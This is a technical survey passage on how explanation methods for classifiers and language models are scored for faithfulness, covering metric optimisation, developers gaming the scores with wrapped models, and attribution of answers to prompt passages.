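Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, averaged over every mask size, depend only on the order in which an explanation ranks the words. A 19-word sentence has about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ possible orders, too many to try, so Zhou and Shah use beam search to look for the ranking with the largest comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. They do this for a RoBERTa model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Edin and colleagues later used beam search to find the limits for normalised AOPC.

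| Explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, 100 rankings kept | 0.740 | 0.020 | 4.37 |
| Beam search, 1 ranking kept | 0.717 | 0.020 | 0.38 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 4.75 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | – |

Hase and colleagues search for masks instead of rankings. Their parallel local search starts from ten random masks of the allowed size. From each one, it repeatedly tries a similar, untested mask and switches to it if the score improves. They allowed every method about 1,000 runs of the model per explanation.

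Parallel local search was the only method that consistently beat random search, which keeps the best of the random masks it tries. It led the next best method by up to 5.4 percentage points on sufficiency and up to 17 on comprehensiveness. LIME scored worse than random search on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. But the comparison favoured the search methods, because they could choose a different mask for each metric and mask size, while LIME had to use one ranking for all of them.

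One ranking can't always contain the best mask of every size. Suppose a model outputs 1 if features 2 and 3 are both present, 0.6 if they aren't but feature 1 is, and 0 otherwise. The best single feature is 1, but the best pair is {2, 3}. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel prove in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) that the ranking with the best insertion area contains the best mask of every size if those masks are nested. A real model's best masks aren't guaranteed to be nested, so someone who needs a single mask should search for that mask.

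Their own method, Ra-NEM, does most of its computation in advance by training a network to rank pixels. For each training image, they draw a random number k, keep only the network's top k pixels, and adjust the network to raise the probability of the original class. The average of this probability over k is the insertion area. On 1,000 new photographs and four classifiers, insertion minus deletion averaged 0.494 for Ra-NEM and 0.422 for RISE. The next best method averaged 0.455, but over only three of the classifiers. Ra-NEM came fifth on VGG16, so training for a metric doesn't guarantee the best score on new images.

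In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) train a similar network, AHA, on deletion and insertion together. They warn that optimising individual pixels could exploit fine-grained weaknesses of the classifier, so they optimise over square blocks of varying size and position and penalise isolated peaks. On a Vision Transformer, AHA scored 0.473 on insertion minus deletion, slightly below the 0.496 of TIS, a slower method that removes sets of image patches. Three further optimisation steps on each test image raised AHA's score to 0.527.

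### Raising the score by changing the model

A developer can also improve the scores by changing the model instead of the explanation. Suppose that ordinary inputs to the four-feature model always have at least three features. The developer makes the model output 1 when only features 1 and 3 are present, and 0 when only features 2 and 4 are. Predictions on ordinary inputs stay the same, but the sufficiency of the mask {1, 3} changes from 0.742 to −0.076, and its comprehensiveness from −0.047 to 0.924. These are the best possible values for an input with a probability of 0.924.

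Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, did this to real language models. Their explanations marked the top 10% of the words, and they wrapped each model as follows:

1. Train a detector to tell whether a text is complete, contains only the marked words, or contains only the unmarked ones. For partial texts, it also has to identify the class that the model predicted for the full text.
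2. If the text is complete, pass it to the original model.
3. If it contains only marked words, output a probability of 1 for the detected class.
4. If it contains only unmarked words, output 0 for that class.

The detector's task is easy because partial texts don't look like normal writing. On film reviews, the detector was right 85% to 94% of the time. The table shows the scores on these reviews, with sufficiency converted so that lower is better.

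| Explanation | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Sufficiency, original | Sufficiency, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

The wrapped models classified the full reviews exactly as well as before. Random words on a wrapped model got a better comprehensiveness score than LIME did on the original model. The paper prints identical scores for random words on a second dataset, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error, but the other rows show the same pattern. Sufficiency had less room to improve because the marked words alone already gave an average confidence of 85.8%.

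Hsia and colleagues say that the wrapper also leaves the explanations unchanged. This clearly holds for attention weights and gradients, which are computed from the full text. LIME runs the model on partial texts, so its explanations stay the same only if it has access to the original model. On two of the five datasets, the wrapper lowered classification scores by up to 1.5 points, presumably because the detector misclassified some full texts as partial.

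The new scores correctly describe how the wrapped model responds to partial texts, but they are unrelated to how it classifies complete ones. This matters most when the developer has a reason to cheat. If a regulator checked a bank's notices by sufficiency alone, the bank could give arbitrary reasons and still pass.

Hsia and colleagues also got good scores from EVAL-X without changing any model. They took the predicted class of each film review and marked the ten words in the review that were most typical of that class in the training data. Given only these words, the evaluator model was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the original model on full reviews. With 100 words, it reached 92.4%. The selections used nothing from the original model except its prediction, so they would be the same even if that model had ignored every marked word.

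### The same label by a different route

Optimising a mask can cause a similar problem in an image classifier that nobody has tampered with. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) optimises the insertion curve with a method called EQO. EQO finds five nested masks, which keep between 10% and 90% of the image, and adjusts each by gradient descent to raise the score of the predicted class. It then averages the masks to rank the pixels.

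EQO had by far the best insertion scores in their comparison, but its maps were scattered specks. Zhang and McMillan suspected that the masked images got the right label through different internal features from the full photograph, which they call pathway rerouting. To test this, they looked at a late layer of the network, which has hundreds of channels that each respond to some visual pattern:

1. Run the network on the full photograph and switch off the channel whose loss lowers the class probability most.
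2. Keep switching off channels in this way until the probability has halved.
3. Repeat the insertion test with those channels off, and divide the new area by the original one.

The result, ρ, is the share of the insertion score that remains without the channels that supported the original prediction. The table shows results for 3,000 ImageNet photographs. The last two rows use ClipGrad, a correction that Zhang and McMillan propose.

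| Method | Insertion, VGG16 | ρ, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 | ρ, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQO | 0.729 | 0.793 | 0.849 | 0.822 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.388 | 0.563 | 0.433 |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.357 | 0.480 | 0.382 |
| EQO with strict ClipGrad | 0.512 | 0.360 | 0.590 | 0.422 |
| EQO with looser ClipGrad | 0.566 | 0.423 | 0.626 | 0.458 |

Switching off the same number of random channels in VGG16 hardly changed any method's score, so the channels chosen in steps 1 and 2 do matter.

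But a high ρ could have another cause. EQO pushes the class score as high as it can, and a very confident prediction can lose a lot of support before its probability changes much. Suppose switching off the channels lowers z by 3. A masked image with z = 2 then falls from a probability of 0.88 to 0.27, while one with z = 8 falls only from 0.9997 to 0.993, even though both could depend on the channels equally.

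Two other results make rerouting more convincing. VGG16's internal activations on the full photograph were much less similar to those on EQO's masked images than to those on other methods' masked images. Zhang and McMillan also ran EQO on an all-black image, once for each of the 999 classes that the network did not already predict. EQO produced the requested label for 94.7% of the classes with VGG16 and 97.1% with ResNet50. The replacement colour was not black, so the mask could draw a pattern by mixing the two colours. A mask's shape can therefore be enough to produce a label, but this test does not measure how often that happens with real photographs.

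ClipGrad changes only the search. It compares each internal activation with its value on the full photograph and ignores any gradient that would move the activation further from that value. A looser version only stops features that were inactive on the full photograph from becoming active. Both versions cut the success rate on black images to 0.1% for these two networks, while scoring better on insertion than any existing method in the comparison. Both also produced more natural activations, but this is weaker evidence because ClipGrad is designed to produce them.

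Neither ρ nor the black-image test is enough alone. Another version of ClipGrad had a typical ρ of 0.424 on VGG16, yet produced the requested label on 95.2% of black-image trials. On a Vision Transformer, a patch-based version of ρ was similar for EQO (0.453) and an existing method (0.467), but the black-image test distinguished EQO, which had a success rate of 99.5%.

### Is it legitimate to optimise a score?

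A mask that a search finds to be sufficient is sufficient for the model and replacement value used in the search. If an engineer wants to know which 10% of the words best preserve a prediction, the mask with the best score is the right answer, however she found it. Zhou and Shah are right that LIME has no advantage for this question.

When a mask is found by searching for high sufficiency, its score is no longer evidence that it explains the prediction on the full input, because the search selects masks that score well. LIME gets its ranking from a linear model, so it could have had poor sufficiency, and a good score is informative. Suppose that one mask in 1,000 triggers a strange response from the model that gives it an excellent score. A single mask chosen without looking at the scores would have a 0.1% chance of being such a mask, but a random search over 1,000 masks would find at least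 one 63% of the time.

Hase and colleagues accept optimising sufficiency and comprehensiveness only for models that have had counterfactual training, which makes masked inputs familiar. In their BoolQ results, the comprehensiveness that parallel local search reached fell from 0.728 to 0.478 after this training. Although the training also changes the model, at least part of the original score probably came from the model's response to unfamiliar inputs.

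Hsia and colleagues set a higher standard for a benchmark, which is that serious efforts to raise the score must bring real progress, as efforts to reduce errors on ImageNet did in computer vision. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness fail this standard if developers may change the model. The wrapper doesn't show that they fail when the model is fixed and only the explanation can change. The EQO results are more relevant to that case and show that insertion fails too, at least for detailed pixel masks.

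Zhou and Shah also point out that any explanation method can serve as a metric. If we scored explanations by how close they are to LIME's, for example, LIME would always score best. A top score is therefore meaningful only if there is a separate argument for the metric. They would prefer to test whether explanations help people with a practical task, such as finding a model's reliance on a spurious pattern.

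### What should a held-out check change?

To tell a good explanation from one that exploits the metric, we need a check that the search did not optimise, and the simplest is a second metric. For example, EQO optimised only insertion, and its deletion area on ResNet50 was 0.207, worse than that of every other method tested (Grad-CAM's was 0.139). But comparing two metrics wouldn't reveal the problem if a method optimised both.

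Zhou and Shah also tested their beam search on several other metrics. It needed to delete 25.2% of the words to change the class, compared with 28.1% for LIME, though LIME did better on the correlation with single-word removals. Adding noise to the rankings lowered the search's scores only slightly faster than those of other methods, which suggests that its scores didn't depend on a few fragile combinations of words. But all these tests delete words from the same model's inputs.

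Planted features are a better check, because the search has no access to the right answer. Zhou and Shah gave reviews random labels and then altered the text to match those labels. The table shows the share of the top k words that were planted, where k is the number of planted words.

| Planted feature | Beam search | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence added to one class only | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
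| A different sentence added to each class | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Common words swapped throughout, in both classes | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The search didn't produce nonsense on these models, but its clear lead on the target metric didn't carry over. It did best when removing the planted sentence made a review look like one from the other class, which is the change that comprehensiveness tests for.

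The test should also replace pixels with a kind of value that the search never used. Ra-NEM came first when Møller and colleagues tested it with zeros, blur and noise, but they had trained it on the same three. Changing only the colour may not be enough, since EQO searched with random solid colours and still had the best insertion scores with a fixed colour. ROAD, which fills gaps from neighbouring pixels, is a harder test. On 5,000 photographs, Schinagl and colleagues found that AHA led TIS by 0.151 on insertion minus deletion, but by only 0.012 on the equivalent ROAD score. The scales aren't identical, but most of the lead seems to depend on how the test removes pixels.

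Some change is normal, since Picard and colleagues found that changing the replacement value alters the ranking even among methods that don't optimise any metric. A much larger fall for the optimised method than for the others would be a warning sign. To guard against a wrapped model, an auditor could wait until the developer has handed over the model before choosing the explanation method, mask size and replacement value. The detector would then receive inputs unlike those in its training, and would probably make more mistakes.

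Changing the model is the hardest check to interpret. Schinagl and colleagues trained AHA for one Vision Transformer and used its maps to explain another. Insertion minus deletion was 9% lower than for a version trained on the second model, compared with a 24% drop for a method that optimises each image separately. This suggests that AHA's maps don't rely on quirks of one network. But maps that suit two models equally well might describe the object in the picture rather than what either model used. Without the extra optimisation steps, AHA receives only the image and the class, so it can't respond to a change in the classifier.

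Changing what the model relies on in a known way is more informative. Schinagl and colleagues trained their classifier further on photographs in which every image of sunglasses also had a small white circle, until it recognised all the sunglasses images with circles. AHA, which they had trained on the original classifier, still highlighted the usual features of sunglasses. As they optimised its map against the new classifier for up to five steps, the highlighted area moved to the circle. They show this for only one planted pattern, but in this case optimising the score revealed a feature the classifier had learned to use that the unoptimised map missed.

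## How are the tests applied to models that write text?

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, so we can easily check whether two inputs get the same class. A language model can give one answer in many wordings. Asked when a bridge opened, it might write "It opened in 1932", and then "The bridge opened in 1932" after we delete a sentence from the prompt. If agreement means identical text, almost any deletion will seem to change the answer. Yet "It opened in 1923" is a different answer from the first, even though only two digits are swapped.

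### What replaces "the same prediction"?

The most common substitute is the probability of the original answer. These models write one token at a time, so the probability of an answer R with tokens r₁, …, r_T, given a prompt x, is

P(R | x) = P(r₁ | x) · P(r₂ | x, r₁) · … · P(r_T | x, r₁, …, r_{T−1}).

We alter the prompt, feed the model the same answer, and measure how far the answer's probability falls. It can fall because the model now gives a higher probability to another wording of the same answer. The fall also depends on the answer's length. If every token's probability drops from 0.9 to 0.8, the log-probability falls by 1.2 for an answer of 10 tokens and by 11.8 for one of 100. And because we score each part of the answer with the earlier parts in view, a year in the first sentence can keep the second sentence probable even when the source has been removed from the prompt.

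Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, found the probability of one particular token too sensitive, since the model chooses from such a large vocabulary. One can instead compare the whole distribution over the next token before and after the change, using the Hellinger distance:

H(p, q) = √(1 − Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)), summed over the vocabulary.

The Hellinger distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. But it doesn't account for what the words mean. If the probability of "big" falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and that of "large" rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the distance is 0.63, the same as if the words were "yes" and "no".

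A third option is to make the model choose from a fixed list of answers. *Jevidence* (2026) removes one part of a document at a time and records the probability of each permitted answer. Prediction agreement can then be measured in the usual way, but only for questions that have such a list, and removing part of the document can stop the model from following the format.

The last option is to check whether two texts mean the same thing. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses BERTScore, which automatically measures similarity in meaning. Automatic measures can miss small changes that matter. In *Cited but Unused* (2026), Abbas, Zia and Windridge replaced a value, usually a year, in the passages given to a model. Some answers used the new value and others kept the old one. A model trained to classify whether one text supports another did no better than chance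 at telling these answers apart, although the altered passages contradicted the answers that kept the old value.

People can also find it hard to judge whether an answer agrees with the source. For example, in about a quarter of the tests on the largest model in that study, the answer contained the new value, followed by an objection that the source seemed wrong.

The choice also depends on access to the model. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that commercial services typically don't provide the full probabilities that the first two options need.

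### Soft sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Researchers can train a masked language model further to handle missing words, but people usually want to explain a text generator as it is, so prompts with missing words remain a problem. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) proposes erasing part of the vector of numbers that represents each token, instead of removing whole tokens. If a token has an attribution score a between 0 and 1, soft sufficiency keeps each number in its vector with probability a and sets it to zero otherwise. Soft comprehensiveness keeps each number with probability 1 − a, so important tokens lose the most.

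Let D be the fall in the prediction's probability when every vector is zero. Then

soft sufficiency = 1 − max(0, f(x) − f(kept)) / D,

soft comprehensiveness = max(0, f(x) − f(removed)) / D.

Higher is better for both, unlike the ordinary sufficiency score.

Suppose that the four features of the running example, z = 3α₁ + 2α₂ − 4α₃ + 2α₄ − 0.5, are words with long vectors, and that keeping a fraction of a vector keeps the same fraction of the word's effect. An attribution method gives them the scores 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.5.

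- Keeping these fractions gives z = 2.7 + 1.2 − 0.4 + 1 − 0.5 = 4 and a probability of 0.982. This is above the original 0.924, so soft sufficiency is 1.
- Removing them leaves 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5 of the words, so z = −2 and the probability is 0.119. A blank input gives 0.378, so D = 0.547 and soft comprehensiveness is 0.805/0.547 = 1.47.

The second score exceeds 1 because a blank input also loses feature 3, which counts against the prediction.

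In a mask, every word has a score of 0 or 1, so each word is either kept whole or removed. The soft metrics are then rescaled versions of the ordinary ones.

Zhao and Aletras tested their metrics with Chan and colleagues' diagnosticity measure, which compares real explanations with random scores and on which a coin toss would score 0.5. Comprehensiveness rose from 0.394 in the hard version to 0.529 in the soft version, and sufficiency from 0.349 to 0.462. Neither soft score is good evidence that the metric can pick out the better of two explanations. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, describe the soft versions as more accurate, which is true relative to the hard ones in that study.

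### Controlling how much of the prompt remains

Soft metrics depend on the size of the scores as well as their order. Squaring the four scores above keeps their order but lowers soft comprehensiveness from 1.47 to 1.24, because the test removes less. If an attribution gives every word a score of 1, one test keeps everything and the other removes everything, so the attribution gets 1 on both metrics without distinguishing between words. *Noiser* (2025) adds the two metrics into a single faithfulness score, which makes this problem worse.

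In January 2026, Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, proposed a correction for decoder-only language models, the kind that writes text token by token:

1. Choose a target share π of the prompt, such as 0.25.
2. Raise every score to a power, and adjust the power until the average score is π.
3. Erase tokens at random using the new scores, and measure how far the next-token distribution moves, as a share of the distance that a blank prompt produces.
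4. Average over 15 random draws, repeat for π from 0.05 to 0.95, and take the area under the curve.

With π = 0.25, the scores 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.5 must be raised to a power of about 3.27, which gives 0.71, 0.19, 0.00 and 0.10. The squared scores must be raised to half that power, which gives the same values, so the two attributions now tie.

The correction can't change a mask, because 0 and 1 stay the same when raised to any positive power. A fair comparison therefore still needs masks of equal size. Huang and Chan's formula also makes one draw per token instead of one per number, so each altered prompt is missing whole tokens and the erasure is soft only on average.

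Huang and Chan tested eight attribution methods and random scores on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Three tasks had fixed answers: classifying the sentiment of long film reviews (IMDb), classifying the sentiment of single sentences, and answering yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ). In the other two tasks, the model explained a character's actions in a short story or continued a biography, and the metric compared distributions at every fifth token. The table shows sufficiency for Llama on IMDb before and after the correction. Grad-ELLM is their own attribution method, which combines gradients with attention.

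| Scores from | Expected words kept | Soft sufficiency, original | Soft sufficiency, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.574 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

Random scores ranked second under the original metric but last once every method kept the same amount. This is strong evidence that the original metric was measuring how much each method kept.

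The corrected comprehensiveness score is less convincing. On Llama, random scores averaged 0.779 over the five tasks, ahead of attention (0.768), Value Zeroing (0.766) and ReAGent (0.761). Grad-ELLM had the best average on both models, but it led by only 0.003 on Mistral. Its 0.919 on Llama depends heavily on a score of 2.398 on BoolQ, and without BoolQ it drops to fourth. A score above 1 means that a partly erased prompt changed the output more than a blank one did, so the BoolQ average may reflect cases where the blank prompt happened to change little. Huang and Chan also tuned the number of network layers Grad-ELLM uses on these same metrics, separately for each dataset and model.

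For the three tasks with fixed answers, Huang and Chan also ran deletion and insertion tests, removing or adding 5% of the tokens at a time and recording how often the answer differed from the original. A high deletion score and a low insertion score are good. On both models, the version of Grad-ELLM from the main experiments came third on deletion and seventh of nine on insertion. They explain that the scores it gives tokens are close together, so a little noise can change the tokens' order, which is all these tests use. Random scores came last or second to last in all these comparisons. On this evidence, counting changed answers is the better test when the possible answers are fixed, and the controlled metrics are more useful for open-ended text.

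### Attribution to passages in a prompt

Many prompts include documents, such as search results, and a user may want to know which sentences led to a statement in the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) treats each sentence of the documents as one feature. A mask marks the sentences to keep, and the test deletes the rest. The remaining text still consists of complete sentences, so it is probably a less unusual input for the model than a prompt with random words missing.

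Their main metric is

top-k drop = ln P(R | full prompt) − ln P(R | prompt without the k top-ranked sentences).

This is comprehensiveness on a logarithmic scale. It works for a mask of k sentences without any ranking.

The attribution method ContextCite resembles LIME, with sentences as the features. It fits a linear model to ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the original answer, and adds a penalty that sets most weights to zero. In one example, 32 runs were enough for 98 sentences, because only two of them seemed to matter. When the researchers planted an instruction in a document to hijack the answer, ContextCite ranked that instruction first more than 95% of the time. This check is useful because the correct attribution is known, but a planted instruction is much easier to identify than one relevant fact among several.

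ContextCite measures which sentences caused a model's statement, but those sentences may not support it. For example, a sentence that the model misreads can cause an error without supporting it. A citation that the model writes itself, like the words Llama 3 selected from film reviews, is a claim that still needs testing.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also use a second metric, the linear datamodeling score. To compute it, they delete random sets of sentences, add up the scores of those that remain, and correlate these sums with the actual probabilities of the answer. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) point out in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* that each metric favours the methods that resemble it. AttriBoT, for example, approximates the effect of removing each passage alone. With one model on a question-answering dataset, it had a top-1 drop of 92.2, against 45.2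 for ContextCite, but ContextCite had a slightly higher linear datamodeling score, 0.87 against 0.85.

Other successors need less computation. According to *Jevidence*, AT2 learns to weight a model's attention so that it predicts the effects of random deletions. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) proves that one can estimate the effect of removing each passage to within a chosen error ε, using a number of runs that depends on ε and not on the number of passages. It argues that linear models like ContextCite's can fail when passages interact. But its guarantee covers only the effect of removing one passage at a time, which can itself be misleading.

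### When two passages contain the same fact

Repeated passages cause the same problem as the three similar words of praise in Zhou and Shah's film review. If the model gives the answer a probability of 0.95 with passage A, passage B or both, and 0.05 with neither, removing either passage alone changes nothing, so each gets a score of zero. Removing both lowers the log probability by ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94.

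A linear model fitted to random deletions does better. Without its penalty, it gives A and B each half the weight that either would get as the only source. With three copies, each gets a quarter. So an essential fact can rank lower just because the document repeats it.

In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly about long documents with charts and tables. They covered either the annotated source of the fact needed for the answer or every known copy of that fact. In one document, for example, a survey figure of 92% appears in two charts and two sentences.

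| Model | Still correct, annotated source covered | Still correct, all copies covered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76.0% | 20.0% |

When the fact had no known copy, covering its source left only 11% to 33% of the answers correct. The samples are small, with 25 to 32 questions per model, and every prompt contained a copy by design, but the effect is too large to be due to chance. ContextCite showed the same pattern, giving the annotated source about a third of the score it gave to sources without copies.

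Yuan and colleagues separate three questions. Covering one region tests whether that region is necessary for the answer, and covering every copy of a fact tests whether the answer depends on that fact. Neither test shows which copy the model read, since the outputs could be the same whichever copy it was.

To cover all copies of the fact without human annotation, a model wrote down the fact, searched the document for other places that might state it, and checked each one. This closed 78% of the gap between covering one source and covering all the annotated ones. Covering every block of text that contained the same number or phrase worked at least as well but hid three times as much of the page.

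### When the model already knows the answer

A model may answer correctly without a passage because it learned the fact in training. Removing the passage then has little effect, however well it supports the answer. Trinh and colleagues trained three models further on documents about cybersecurity, then gave them passages from those documents and passages they had not seen. The scores from ContextCite and two other methods based on the answer's probability shifted downwards. The rankings before and after the extra training overlapped by only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 is perfect overlap.

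Trinh and colleagues consider this unfaithful, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score even if the model can answer without it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that an answer from memory should not be attributed to the prompt. The second view fits a test of causes better, because when the model can answer without the passage, a low score correctly describes the effect of removing it. However, a low score doesn't show that the passage is irrelevant, so it isn't a reason to discard it.

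Running the model with no passages helps to interpret a low score. Trinh and colleagues use accuracy on questions with known answers and compute

share recovered = (accuracy with top passages only − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none),

share lost = (accuracy with all − accuracy without top passages) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none).

Before the extra training, the largest model got 57% of the benefit of the full context from ContextCite's top passage alone, but lost only 7% when that passage was removed. The other passages could supply most of the same information.

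None of this shows whether a particular answer came from memory. The substitution test of Abbas and colleagues addresses this more directly by replacing the true year in the passages with a false one. If the model still gives the true year, it presumably answered from memory. Depending on the model, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers that the test could classify gave the true year. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these answers still cited a passage.

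Deletion scores were poor at identifying such answers. On one model, ContextCite's AUROC was 0.507, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best signals compared the model's next-token distribution with and without the passages, at the exact position of the year, and their AUROC averaged 0.79 over six models. Even these signals mostly detect what the model can answer without the passages. The model used in the ContextCite test could give the original value with no passage in 220 cases, but it followed the altered passage in 191 of them.

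The substitution test's results also depend on the choice of replacement. On that model, the share of answers from memory was 4.6% when the false year was 2 to 5 years off and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. A model that normally answers from the passage may answer from memory when the date is absurd. An earlier version of the test also left the original year in the passages' titles, so a model could take it from there and appear to be answering from memory. Correcting this, and excluding questions that contained the year, roughly halved the measured rates.
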